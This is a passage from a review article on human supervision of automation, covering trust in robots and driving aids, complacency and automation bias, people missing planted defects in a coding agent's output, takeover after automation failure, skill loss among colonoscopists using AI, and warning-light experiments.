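Ebinger and colleagues attribute these differences to risk, but the car also swerved slightly towards the lane marking four times during the high-risk drive, so some of the lost trust may have been a reaction to the car's worse driving.

On a third drive, the car twice swerved strongly into the next lane for about 20 seconds. Participants' trust fell by about a third, whether the swerves came early or late in the drive. Among those who saw the early swerves, trust gradually recovered in full. They also watched the road more as soon as the car failed, but went back to their videos before their trust had fully recovered.

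The two experiments differ in how easily people could notice a change. Anyone in a car would notice it swerving into the next lane, but when the assistant's reliability dropped from 80 to 70 per cent, the only sign was five more wrong answers in a block of 50. Many industrial faults are similarly hard to notice. A camera that gradually drifts out of focus makes a few more mistakes each week, and an operator may keep trusting it as much as before.

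### Trust in robots

Robots can physically hurt people, but their performance still seems to matter most for trust. In a 2011 meta-analysis, Peter Hancock and colleagues found that trust was most strongly associated with the robot's characteristics, especially its performance. It was moderately associated with the setting, and they found little evidence that the person's characteristics made a difference.

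Yet people may follow a robot that has just performed badly. In 2016, Paul Robinette and colleagues had a robot guide 26 people to a room, and for half of them it navigated poorly on the way. The researchers then set off fire alarms and released artificial smoke. All 26 people followed the robot's directions instead of leaving the way they had come in. In small follow-up tests, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still didn't go back to the entrance.

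This is striking evidence that people relied on the robot, but weaker evidence that they trusted it. People in a smoky, unfamiliar building have little confidence in their own judgement, so on Lee and Moray's account they might follow a robot they only partly trust. They may also have thought that a robot built for emergencies had information about the fire, or that a university wouldn't put them in real danger. None of these explanations should reassure designers of evacuation robots much, because people would still end up in the dark room.

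The demands of a task can also change trust. In *Impact of Cognitive Load on Human Trust in Hybrid Human-Robot Collaboration* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024), 54 people aged 18 to 31 took turns with a robot to build a pyramid of ten blocks. Participants could take control before each of the robot's moves, but they then lost the payment for that block. If the pyramid collapsed, they lost everything they had earned. They trusted the robot more when the task was mentally demanding. That could be dangerous in a factory if operators trust a robot more because they are busy, not because it is working well. However, Guo and colleagues cite a study of a missile-defence game in which a high mental load reduced trust.

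Researchers have also staged faults in cobots, which are robots built to work close to people without a fence. In *Analyzing Stress and Perceived Safety in Human-Cobot Collaboration*, 80 people did assembly tasks with a cobot, either taking turns or working at the same time. In preliminary results, errors reduced both trust and how safe people felt. Mistakes in the robot's movements caused stronger stress reactions than failures, which mainly made the robot seem less reliable. Trust recovered more easily when the system used both sound and visual signals to show what was happening.

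A robot's lapse can also damage more than people's trust in its competence. *Trust Repair in Performance, Process, and Purpose Factors of Human-Robot Trust* reports that when a robot partner violated people's trust, they thought worse of its performance, process and purpose. In the pasteurisation experiments, by contrast, changes in the plant's performance mainly affected ratings of performance. People have little reason to wonder about a pump's motives, but they may treat a robot partner more as they would a colleague who has let them down.

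These experiments probably understate the effect of a serious accident. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) used only three failures per session, all harmless for ethical reasons, and recommends tests in industrial and other settings where more is at stake.

### How well questionnaires predict behaviour

Most of this research measures trust by asking people about it, which is useful to a firm only if the answers predict what operators do. In the simulated plants, the answers did predict what operators did. Muir and Moray found that operators used automation they trusted and rejected automation they distrusted, and that they monitored it less the more they trusted it. Lee also found that operators checked automation they didn't trust more often.

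Outside those plants, the link is weaker or less consistent. Among the dermatologists, trust explained only 5.8 per cent of the variance in how far they moved towards the AI system's advice. In the pixel experiment, people's accuracy changed with the assistant's reliability, but their trust ratings did not. Ebinger and colleagues found that trust and monitoring changed together when the risk rose, but they note that earlier driving studies disagree about whether people who report more trust watch the road less.

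The difference may come partly from when people were asked to rate their trust. Lee's participants did so repeatedly while running one plant, so changes in a person's ratings could be matched with changes in that person's behavior. The dermatologists rated the system once, after all 24 decisions, and the analysis compared one doctor with another. Trust ratings may be more useful for detecting that an operator has begun to doubt a machine than for predicting which of two operators will catch its next mistake.

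Researchers also use different questions to measure trust. *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (De Souza, Sousa and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 publications on trust in robots. Ten didn't define trust, and nine used questions of their own, so two studies that both report "trust" may have measured different things. Researchers can also have people bet money. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026), participants watched videos of a robot that was supposed to put a water bottle in the bin, and bet on whether it would succeed. They lost $2 each time they bet on the robot and it failed. A bet is closer to reliance than a rating is, though it isn't the same as standing next to the robot.

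Evidence from people who run industrial machines for a living is scarce. Only five publications in the review by de Souza and colleagues concerned industrial automation, a category that included construction. The dermatologists were practising professionals, but they judged images in an online survey rather than while seeing patients. The best evidence from working plants in Lee and See's review comes from field studies by Shoshana Zuboff, who found that operators already used to computers trusted new computerised systems more. Lee and See also cite a comparison in which pilots trusted and used automation more than students did. Results from students could therefore underestimate how much experienced operators rely on familiar machines.

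Factory managers who want to know whether operators rely on a machine appropriately would learn more from the operators' decisions than from a survey. They could record how often operators accept the machine's correct output and how often they reject its errors, as in the dermatology study. The second rate is harder to measure because managers first have to find the errors that operators missed.

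## Why supervisors miss machine errors

Operators miss machine errors through complacency and automation bias. In complacency, they have turned their attention to other work because the machine usually works, so they aren't looking when it fails. In automation bias, they are dealing with the item the machine got wrong, but they rely on its advice, or the absence of an alert, instead of looking for evidence themselves. In the casting cell that sorts without waiting for approval, an operator who spends the whole shift on a second cell and never opens the log is complacent if the log needed checking. An operator who opens a casting's entry, reads "accept" and moves on without looking at the photographs shows automation bias.

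### Attention moves to other tasks

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people used a simple flight simulation on a personal computer, tracking a target and managing fuel by hand while software monitored the aircraft's systems.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), an earlier report on 24 adults, describes the method. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, the pointer on one of four dials drifted away from the centre. Usually the software detected the fault, a red light came on and the pointer returned to normal within four seconds. When the software missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key. Participants knew that the software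 was imperfect and that they had to catch the faults it missed.

For one group, the software's reliability never changed. It detected 14 of every 16 faults (87.5 per cent) for half the group and 9 of every 16 (56.25 per cent) for the other half. For the second group, it alternated between those two rates every ten minutes. Average reliability was therefore about 72 per cent in both groups.

People whose software varied in reliability were soon catching more than 80 per cent of the faults it missed, while people whose software had constant reliability caught far fewer. The difference wasn't significant in the first ten minutes but was in every later period. When the software stopped working altogether for the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but didn't catch up with the other group.

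In the 1993 experiments, the gap appeared after about 20 minutes. When participants had no other task, it vanished, and they detected failures very efficiently whether or not the software's reliability varied. So they could see the failures, but missed them because they were attending to something else. The instructions may also have contributed. In the 1992 report, the researchers told participants to focus on tracking and fuel because the monitoring was automated. Both groups heard this, so it doesn't explain the difference between them.

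People monitored the software with constant reliability about equally badly whether it caught 56 or 87.5 per cent of the faults. Each condition had so few people that the experiment could have missed a moderate difference, but the result still counts against the idea that people relax only when a machine is nearly perfect. Parasuraman and colleagues based their prediction on the work of the psychologist Ellen Langer, who argued that people form a view of a device early on and stop revising it if the device always behaves the same way.

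Attention can also drift when there is nothing else to do. Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, asked 12 people to supervise a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes and judge whether each significant change it made followed a rule. The changes came 8 to 92 seconds apart, and people responded more slowly after longer waits. In the seconds before those changes, their eyes had also moved around the display less, pausing fewer times but for longer.

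As the session went on, people blinked more often and for longer, and looked at each point more briefly. Ficarella and colleagues interpret the blinking as declining alertness and the reduced scanning after long waits as disengagement from the task. If they are right, even a well-rested operator can disengage during a quiet period.

The participants judged about 90 per cent of the changes correctly, however long they had waited. But the analysis left out the trials in which they gave no answer, roughly a tenth of the total, and those presumably include changes they failed to notice. The experiment therefore shows that waiting slows people down, but not that it makes them miss more changes. The eye measurements are also not yet accurate enough for a useful alarm. At best, they correctly predicted whether a response would be fast or slow 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for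 guessing.

### The machine's answer replaces the search

The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier studied automation bias for several years with NASA's support. They distinguished errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because an automated aid doesn't report it, from errors of commission, in which a person follows the aid's wrong instruction without checking it or despite evidence against it.

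Skitka's *Automation* describes an experiment with 80 students on another flight simulation. The simulation contained 100 events that required them to press a button, such as a gauge entering its red zone or the aircraft passing a marked point on the map. Half the students had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. It failed to announce six events, and on six other occasions it gave a wrong instruction. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

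Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41 per cent, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3 per cent. Pressing any button counted as noticing, so these figures measure whether students saw the event, not whether they responded correctly. Students also followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

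Overestimating the aid's reliability doesn't explain these errors. On average, the students thought it announced 81 per cent of events, when it announced 94 per cent. Those who thought it failed more often tended to make fewer errors, but even a group that underestimated the aid followed most of its wrong instructions. Students who felt the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. This correlation doesn't show that the feeling caused the errors, because some students may have adopted that view afterwards to explain how they had worked.

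Adding a second person made no significant difference to either kind of error in another experiment by Skitka, which compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. Across both groups, the averages were 1.85 errors of omission and 3.25 errors of commission, out of a possible six each.

Professional pilots also make these errors. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits a set of simulated flights with similar traps. Trying to make some pilots more accountable for their performance had no significant effect. But pilots who already felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other instruments, and made fewer errors. When the pilots explained their decisions afterwards, they tended to "remember" expected cues that hadn't been there. An operator's sincere statement that they checked the instruments is therefore weak evidence that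 they did.

### Supervising a coding agent

An AI agent often gives its supervisor finished work, and there may be no gauge to show that it is wrong, so the supervisor has to produce that evidence. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people do this when an agent writes code. They began by interviewing 12 regular users of AI, one of whom said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

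The researchers then asked 36 people aged 19 to 35 to complete six short programming tasks with an agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct piece of code, one that visibly failed a set of automatic checks, and one that passed them despite a hidden defect. The researchers planted the defects and varied the order. Participants had to get the code through the checks before handing it over, but they knew the checks covered only basic functions.

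One task was to add up each member's charges and subtract their refunds. The defective code ignored the refunds. Running the supplied example again wouldn't necessarily reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero. A participant could also find the mistake by reading the code.

Participants found and fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (28 per cent) and 18 of 35 in the second (51 per cent). The researchers traced what happened with each of the 43 defects that remained.

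| What the participant did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, for example by rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem, but not the actual one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it successfully | 4 |

In more than half of these cases, the participant did extra work that looked like oversight but had little chance of exposing the defect. One of these participants explained that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct", where "both" meant the test cases and the required checks. This resembles an error of omission in the flight simulation, because the participant treated the absence of a warning as evidence that nothing was wrong. Five participants looked at evidence of the defect and misread it. Only six cases fit the usual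 picture of a supervisor who doesn't bother to check.

Before the second round, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. They checked about as often in that round, but their checks were better targeted, and the share who recognised the defect rose from 31 to 54 per cent. One participant said that an unexpected failure had made them suspect a trap. Few employees get a list of their hidden errors after three tasks, so the first-round result is probably closer to ordinary work.

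In 34 of the 43 misses, or 79 per cent, the participant rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when participants had fixed the defect than when they had missed it (4.30 against 4.12 in the first round, and 4.22 against 3.94 in the second). Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 on those where they missed it, but some of the extra time must have gone on repairing the code rather than checking it more carefully.

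In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) also found that confidence can be a poor guide to performance. They analysed data from 36 military personnel trained to find threats on the sea floor, who searched sonar images during more than 24 hours without sleep. Software marked likely targets but made mistakes. As the participants grew tired, they detected targets as accurately as before, but their confidence became a worse indicator of whether they were right. The participants worked without the software only once, while still alert, so the experiment can't show whether the software kept their accuracy up.

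Skill made some difference to the coding results. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Results varied even more by defect. Nine of 12 participants fixed the refund error, but only one of 12 noticed and fixed code that wrongly merged two classes when one began just as the other ended. A different set of six tasks could therefore easily have produced a much higher or lower average.

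The study also suggests that vigilance may fade quickly after a visible failure. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the task came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct piece of code came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive because the 11 tasks came from just six people, so it does not establish that a single success is enough to make people stop looking. The difference remained after they adjusted for task difficulty. However, participants fixed about 39 per cent of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round. If the effect of a failure simply wore off, their success rate should have fallen back to about that level, not to 9 per cent. Chance, or something about those six people, may well explain part of the drop.

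Programmers at work might do better or worse than these participants. The agent was wrong in four of the six tasks, which should have made participants more suspicious than an agent that rarely fails would. But one participant said the tasks felt unimportant and that they would check more if the stakes were high.

### When an imperfect aid is worse than none

An operator who always follows an aid is as accurate as the aid. An aid that is right 80 per cent of the time therefore makes an operator worse if they would be right 90 per cent of the time alone, but better if they would be right only 60 per cent of the time. An operator who can tell good advice from bad could benefit from a much less accurate aid, provided that judging the advice doesn't take too much time.

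Researchers have looked for a general threshold of reliability below which an aid harms performance. In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon collected 35 comparisons of people working with and without an imperfect aid. They scored each by whether the aid had significantly helped or harmed performance, and fitted a line relating the scores to the aid's reliability. The line crossed from harm to benefit at 70 per cent reliability, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 63 to 77. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, put the threshold at 70 to 75 per cent. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect*, people may keep depending on an aid below the threshold even when they would do better to ignore it.

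Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration. They used a partly different set of studies and measured the size of each effect, not only its statistical significance. They estimated the reliability threshold at 65 per cent, but with a confidence interval from 39 to 72. Reliability explained only about a quarter of the variation in how much the aids helped. Just two of the 12 studies found that an aid did harm. Both came from the same research group and used similar tasks, and without them the data would have given no threshold.

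An aid's reliability, the percentage of cases it gets right, can also hide what it gets wrong. One aid in the analysis was right 95 per cent of the time but detected only 40 per cent of the targets. Targets were rare, so most of its correct responses were cases where there was no target and it gave no alert.

Rein and colleagues had the same problem with software they wanted to assess, which warns air traffic controllers when two aircraft are likely to come too close. Its reliability was above the threshold when they counted a large set of aircraft pairs that it had correctly ignored, and below it when they counted none. A firm can't apply a 70 per cent rule until it has decided which correct decisions not to warn should count towards reliability, and that choice could determine whether the aid passes.

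Zhang and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which students sorted shapes into two categories. Students responded more slowly with an aid that was right half the time than with no aid. An aid that was right 82 per cent of the time did not significantly change their speed. The researchers excluded four of the 36 students from the analysis because they usually got the difficult shapes wrong when the more accurate aid misled them. These four may have been the most prone to automation bias, so the results could understate the damage an aid can do.

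People can also underuse a good aid. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants used a fairly accurate aid that also showed how certain its judgments were. They combined its judgments with their own much less efficiently than pairs of people combine theirs, and the results suggested that they greatly underused the aid. Zhang and colleagues cite another experiment in which people working with an aid did worse than the aid would have done alone. In such cases, advising people to be more sceptical of the machine could worsen their performance.

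### Worse supervision can come with better results

Whether overreliance does harm depends on the comparison, although the experiments on complacency and automation bias seem to imply that it always does. Suppose a machine processes 10,000 items and its supervisor corrects some of its errors. The firm then replaces the machine with a more reliable one, and the supervisor pays less attention.

| | Machine errors | Errors caught | Errors left |
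|---|---|---|---|
| Old machine | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| New machine | 10 | 2 | 8 |

The supervisor now catches 20 per cent of the errors instead of 60 per cent, but the number that escape still falls from 40 to 8 because the new machine makes only 10. A supervisor as vigilant as before would have caught six of those 10 and missed four. Overreliance therefore doubles the number of errors that escape, although the firm is still much better off than it was with the old machine.

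The same thing happened in Skitka's experiment. Over all 100 events, students with the aid made an average of 11.3 errors and students without it made 16.3. More than half of the aided group's errors came from the 12 events on which the aid failed. On the other 88, the aid prevented more errors than it caused on those 12.

Supervision doesn't always get worse as machines become more reliable. In the 1992 flight simulation, among people whose software had constant reliability, those with the more reliable version caught about the same share of its failures as those with the less reliable one. They had two faults to catch every ten minutes instead of seven, so fewer faults escaped.

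These counts give every error the same weight. If each of the old machine's 40 remaining errors costs £100 and each of the new machine's 8 costs £1,000, the total cost rises from £4,000 to £8,000. The new arrangement becomes more expensive once its remaining errors cost, on average, more than five times as much as the old ones. This could happen in the casting cell if the old software's errors were mostly scrapping good castings, while the new software's few errors are accepting cracked brake parts.

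## Taking over after a failure, and the loss of skill

If the automatic controller of a chemical reactor breaks down, operators may have to run the reactor by hand until engineers repair the controller. This return to manual control is called a takeover. Operators may get only a few minutes' notice before doing a job they haven't done for months.

### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, drew mainly on process plants to explain why takeovers tend to go badly. She began with designers who think operators are unreliable and try to remove them from the system. These designers can automate only the tasks they know how to automate, so operators keep the rest, which can be an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody planned as a job or thought much about supporting.

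Operators also get the new task of monitoring the automation. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Plants therefore need alarms, but then someone has to notice when an alarm fails. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes a Northwest Airlines crew that took off from Detroit in 1987 with the wing flaps wrongly set. The crew had relied on a warning system that didn't work, and only one person on board survived. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve the problem either, because, as Bainbridge noted, people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

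Even an attentive operator may be unable to judge what the computer is doing. The firm installed the computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so nobody can check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the firm automated the decisions because human judgement wasn't good enough, the operator's judgement is a poor check on them.

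An automatic controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 over the Pacific whose crew didn't realise that an engine was failing, because the autopilot was correcting for it. When the autopilot stopped correcting, the plane fell thousands of feet before the pilots regained control.

An operator who takes over after a failure needs skills that the automation has given them no chance to practise. Bainbridge cited studies of operators moving a process to a new setting. Experienced operators did it smoothly with very few actions, while beginners overshot and sent the process swinging around the target. A formerly experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may perform like a beginner. They make a change, wait for the result, and can't tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or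 from their own correction. They also need more skill than ordinary running required, because something is already wrong when they take over.

The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice on the job. Bainbridge called this perhaps the final irony.

She based her argument on what psychologists knew about skill, memory and attention, and her paper included little data from automated plants. She did know of one plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. She used it to show how much skill matters to people, partly because skilled operators know they can take over if they have to.

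### Three things an operator can lose

Lost situation awareness is one of three causes of poor takeover in Bainbridge's account. Operators who controlled a plant by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over at once has no time for that and must decide with very little information.

Another cause is lost manual skill, especially in judging how large a correction to make and when. The last is lost knowledge of the process, which operators need to diagnose an unfamiliar fault or invent a response to it. Bainbridge argued that people develop this knowledge by using it and seeing the results, and that they recall it less easily when they seldom use it. Classroom teaching without practical exercises is a poor substitute.

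An operator can suffer one of these losses without the others. Someone who ran a reactor by hand yesterday but has spent the last hour on other work may lack only knowledge of its current state. A newcomer who has watched the screens all day may know every reading but not which valve to close. Bainbridge feared that early automated plants depended on former manual operators, whose skills later generations wouldn't have.

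The speed of the failure determines how much each loss matters. If the process can run for several minutes without intervention, an operator has time to work out what it is doing before acting. If it gets out of control within seconds, as Bainbridge said a pressurised water reactor can, even a well-informed operator is too slow. She thought such a process needed a reliable automatic response, and that if engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they shouldn't build the plant.

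### Takeover in the laboratory

Most takeover experiments last no more than a few hours, so they can show what happens when people lose track of a task but reveal little about skills that fade over months.

In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that reproduces a specialist's decisions, and then made the system fail. People with low situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure. People's awareness depended heavily on how much control they had kept before the failure. Endsley and Kiris thought awareness most likely fell because people had gone from working out decisions to passively receiving them.

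Endsley and Kaber later had 30 students try ten levels of automation in a simple computer task, clearing coloured boxes before they reached the centre of the screen. In some trials, the computer handed back full control three times, for a minute each. In others, the researchers froze the display and asked the students what was happening. Students cleared the most boxes when they chose the strategy themselves and the computer helped carry it out. But according to *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), they recovered worse from failures when the automation had been carrying out the task for them. Their situation awareness had tended to rise with the level of automation, so losing track of the task probably wasn't the only reason they recovered worse.

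Wickens and colleagues call the general pattern the "lumberjack effect", because taller trees fall harder. More automation improves performance and lowers workload while it works, but worsens performance when it fails. Linda Onnasch led their 2014 test of the idea, a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. This is the analysis that Jamieson and Skraaning criticised for relying on students. The degree of automation had an average rank correlation of 0.51 with routine performance and −0.34 with performance after a takeover, which nine of the experiments measured. Workload and situation awareness both fell with more automation, but these trends were weaker and less consistent.

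The analysis also suggested that the damage is greatest when a machine goes from interpreting information to choosing the action. Six experiments compared automation on either side of this boundary, and the correlation with takeover performance was −0.90, but only two of the six had measured takeover. The idea is plausible because people who still choose the action have a reason to keep track of events, but two experiments can't establish the size of the effect.

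*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) tested this contrast with many more people. The researchers trained 204 students to manage simulated air traffic and to spot pairs of aircraft that would come too close. Half the students then worked with software that highlighted pairs at the same altitude on converging paths, and decided which ones needed action. The other half had software that resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft higher. Each student worked through three half-hour scenarios containing 30 conflicts. Both versions missed the same six, which the students had to find and resolve themselves.

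Students with the more automated version took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the missed conflicts. An aircraft flying at 510 knots covers about 1.7 nautical miles in that time, and the simulation required aircraft to stay 5 nautical miles apart. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how many of the missed conflicts they resolved. The students with the less automated version were more involved, but they also raised more false alarms.

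This result probably reflects attention or awareness more than lost skill, because every student had practised resolving conflicts by hand shortly before the test. Griffiths and colleagues didn't measure situation awareness, so they can't tell whether the slower group had lost track of the traffic or was checking the software less.

Their main aim was to predict when a person would be bad at taking over. Every three minutes, students rated their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement from 1 to 10. When a student's workload rating was one point above their own average, the odds that they would resolve a missed conflict fell by a factor of 1.75. Someone who usually resolves 80 per cent of them would then resolve about 70 per cent. A one-point rise in fatigue cut the odds by a factor of 1.40, while a one-point rise in trust raised them by a factor of 1.36.

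A firm couldn't yet use such ratings to decide when to change the level of automation. In an earlier experiment by the same group, higher trust made people slower to take over from the more automated software, and workload made no difference. The new experiment repeated that condition with the same number of students but didn't reproduce the trust result or an earlier result on fatigue.

### Nuclear operators in a realistic simulator

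The evidence from professional operators is mixed. One experiment in the meta-analysis found the trade-off among airline pilots, but Jamieson and Skraaning did not find it among licensed nuclear control-room crews. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, the crews carried out procedures in a full simulator, by hand and with three degrees of automated help. Their situation awareness rose with automation, and the expected decline in how they handled failures did not appear.

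Wickens and colleagues replied that the failure was in the plant, when it should have been in the software. The crews were testing the plant's pressure relief system with software that guided them through the steps. A valve didn't close, but the software went on working. More capable software might well help a crew deal with a stuck valve. A test of takeover would have required the software to shut down or suggest a wrong step.

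They also objected to the measure of situation awareness, which asked operators how important various plant readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The operators' own ratings of out-of-the-loop problems did follow the predicted pattern. The experiment had only eight crews for each order of conditions, which may have been too few to reveal a difference in how crews handled failures, and it had no measure of routine performance for comparison.

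In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) had already defended the awareness measure, noting that it responded to differences between scenarios and had worked well in another experiment. They held to their conclusions in their response to the critique, *The Harder They Fall* (2020).

*Apostasy* describes three other simulator studies. In one, automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no effect on workload, awareness or the handling of failures. The participants worked alone and didn't have to use the software. One slide describes them as mostly engineers, although a later table lists them as licensed operators. In another study, automation took a simulated reactor from a cold start to half power, and operators helped when something failed. Experts searching the records found 17 probable cases of operators falling out of the loop. Jamieson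 and Skraaning examined these and concluded that the expected decline in performance was absent. But the study varied things like staffing and displays and kept automation high throughout, so it can't show how the crews would have done with less automation. The third study, from 1998, deliberately changed the scenarios along with the level of automation, and Jamieson and Skraaning got ambiguous results when they reanalysed it.

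The main reason for the disagreement seems to be that the studies tested different kinds of failure. Low statistical power could hide a decline in performance, but it doesn't readily explain why awareness appeared to rise. Expertise may matter too, since licensed operators know things about the plant that students don't, and crew members can tell each other what they have missed. The nuclear studies are good evidence that automation doesn't always leave professionals less aware of what matters in the plant, but they provide much less evidence about how the same crews would cope if the automation itself broke down.

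*Impact of Automation*, by Balfe and colleagues, reports a similar benefit in another complex control environment. Perceived workload fell as automation increased, during both normal running and disruption, and performance varied least between people at the highest level of automation. As in the nuclear experiment, however, the disruption affected the work and did not involve losing the automation.

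### Skill over months

To find out whether people lose skill, researchers have to test them without the machine after they have used it for a while. A study of colonoscopy did roughly this. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can highlight possible growths on the screen.

In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues reported on four Polish centres where doctors had begun using such software for some of their examinations. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

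| Examinations without AI | Patients | Share with at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After it arrived | 648 | 22.4% |

The drop of six percentage points was statistically significant, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the result.

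The study was observational, so something else could have changed at the same time. The two groups were different patients, and there was no comparison with centres that hadn't introduced AI. The doctors were also busier in the second period, with 1,382 examinations, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. Tired or hurried doctors may find fewer growths with or without AI.

Even if the software did cause the drop, the doctors may not have lost any ability. They may have become used to a screen that pointed out growths and searched less carefully when it didn't. A reminder might correct that habit within a day, whereas a lost skill would take practice to recover. A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without the software for several months, test both groups without it, and follow them to see whether any difference disappeared.

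The result still bears on Bainbridge's argument in a way the takeover experiments can't, because the doctors knew the software was off and were examining the patient themselves from the start. They hadn't lost track of a process that a machine was running, so if the effect is real, it must come from their skills or habits.

### Does overseeing AI agents make people worse at it?

In their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. They claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". Agents produce plans, messages and actions faster than people can review them, so people begin to approve them without looking closely. They then get less practice in questioning evidence and doing the work themselves, and become less able to catch the next mistake.

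There is direct evidence that people oversee agents badly. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also cite users who reported "approval fatigue". In a coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants often missed silent defects. These findings show poor oversight at one point in time but not a loss of skill, because the person's oversight could have been just as poor when they began.

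The evidence that the ability declines is less direct. Mitchell and colleagues draw on studies of automation and of people who use AI for other kinds of work. One example is early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model. Reduced connectivity is an indirect sign of lost ability, and writing an essay with a chatbot is a different task from supervising an agent that edits files. The colonoscopy study is more relevant because it measured professional performance without the machine, but those doctors had used the machine as an aid while doing the work themselves.

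Bainbridge's reasoning also applies only partly to programmers who oversee coding agents. Watching a reactor gives an operator no practice in controlling it by hand, but reading and testing an agent's code exercises the skills needed to oversee the agent. Participants in the coding experiment recognised more defects in their second round, after they had seen their earlier results. Programmers who review carefully might therefore keep or even improve their ability to review, although they could become slower at writing code. Those who approve code without reading it practise neither reviewing nor writing. The claim that overseers lose skill is more convincing for them, but the cause would be their failure to review the code.

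The argument is also stronger for people who never learned the work. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of an experienced developer who uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language. The developer has no skill in that language to lose, but may never learn enough to recognise a subtle mistake. Bainbridge had a similar worry about the plant operators who would follow the generation that had worked manually.

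A direct test would follow programmers for several months while some supervised agents and others wrote most of their code by hand. Researchers would give both groups code with planted defects at the beginning and the end and compare how their scores changed. They would also need to record how carefully the supervisors reviewed the agents' work, to separate the effect of supervising agents from the effect of neglecting to supervise them.

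Mitchell and colleagues also describe a potential feedback loop in which poor oversight makes later agents worse. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, so careless approvals could teach those agents that bad work is acceptable. The loop could begin without any loss of skill, since a tired expert's careless approval is as misleading as a beginner's. The harm would depend on whether developers used human approvals for training and how well they filtered out the careless ones.

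## What helps supervisors catch errors

A remedy for poor supervision has to help people catch more of the machine's errors without making them reject much more of its correct output, since someone who rejects everything catches every error. The sorting cell handles 360 castings an hour and gets about two of them wrong, so a warning that made the operator hold back an extra 2 per cent of the good castings would needlessly stop about seven an hour. Many studies measure neither effect and instead report whether people trusted the machine more or found the work easier. The only studies described here that followed working operators for months come from airport baggage screening.

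### Staged failures and warning lights

In *How to achieve human-centered automation*, Legler and Bullinger (2025) staged robot failures to test whether a warning made people respond to them. Forty-eight people, mostly students, worked in a model factory with a heavy-load robot that held out part of a car's front axle. They raised or lowered the part with a hand gesture, then attached eight strips of tape to it. In some rounds, a hidden experimenter made the arm jerk the wrong way for about ten seconds. Participants were told to stop and return to a safety zone if they noticed anything abnormal.

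For half of the participants, lights on the robot turned orange during a failure and a screen showed what was wrong. The others had no such feedback. The researchers counted a failure as disregarded if the timing showed that a participant had started attaching strips while the arm was still moving.

| | First failure in a round | Second failure in a round |
|---|---|---|
| Disregarded without feedback | 47% | 42% |
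| Disregarded with feedback | 5% | 3% |

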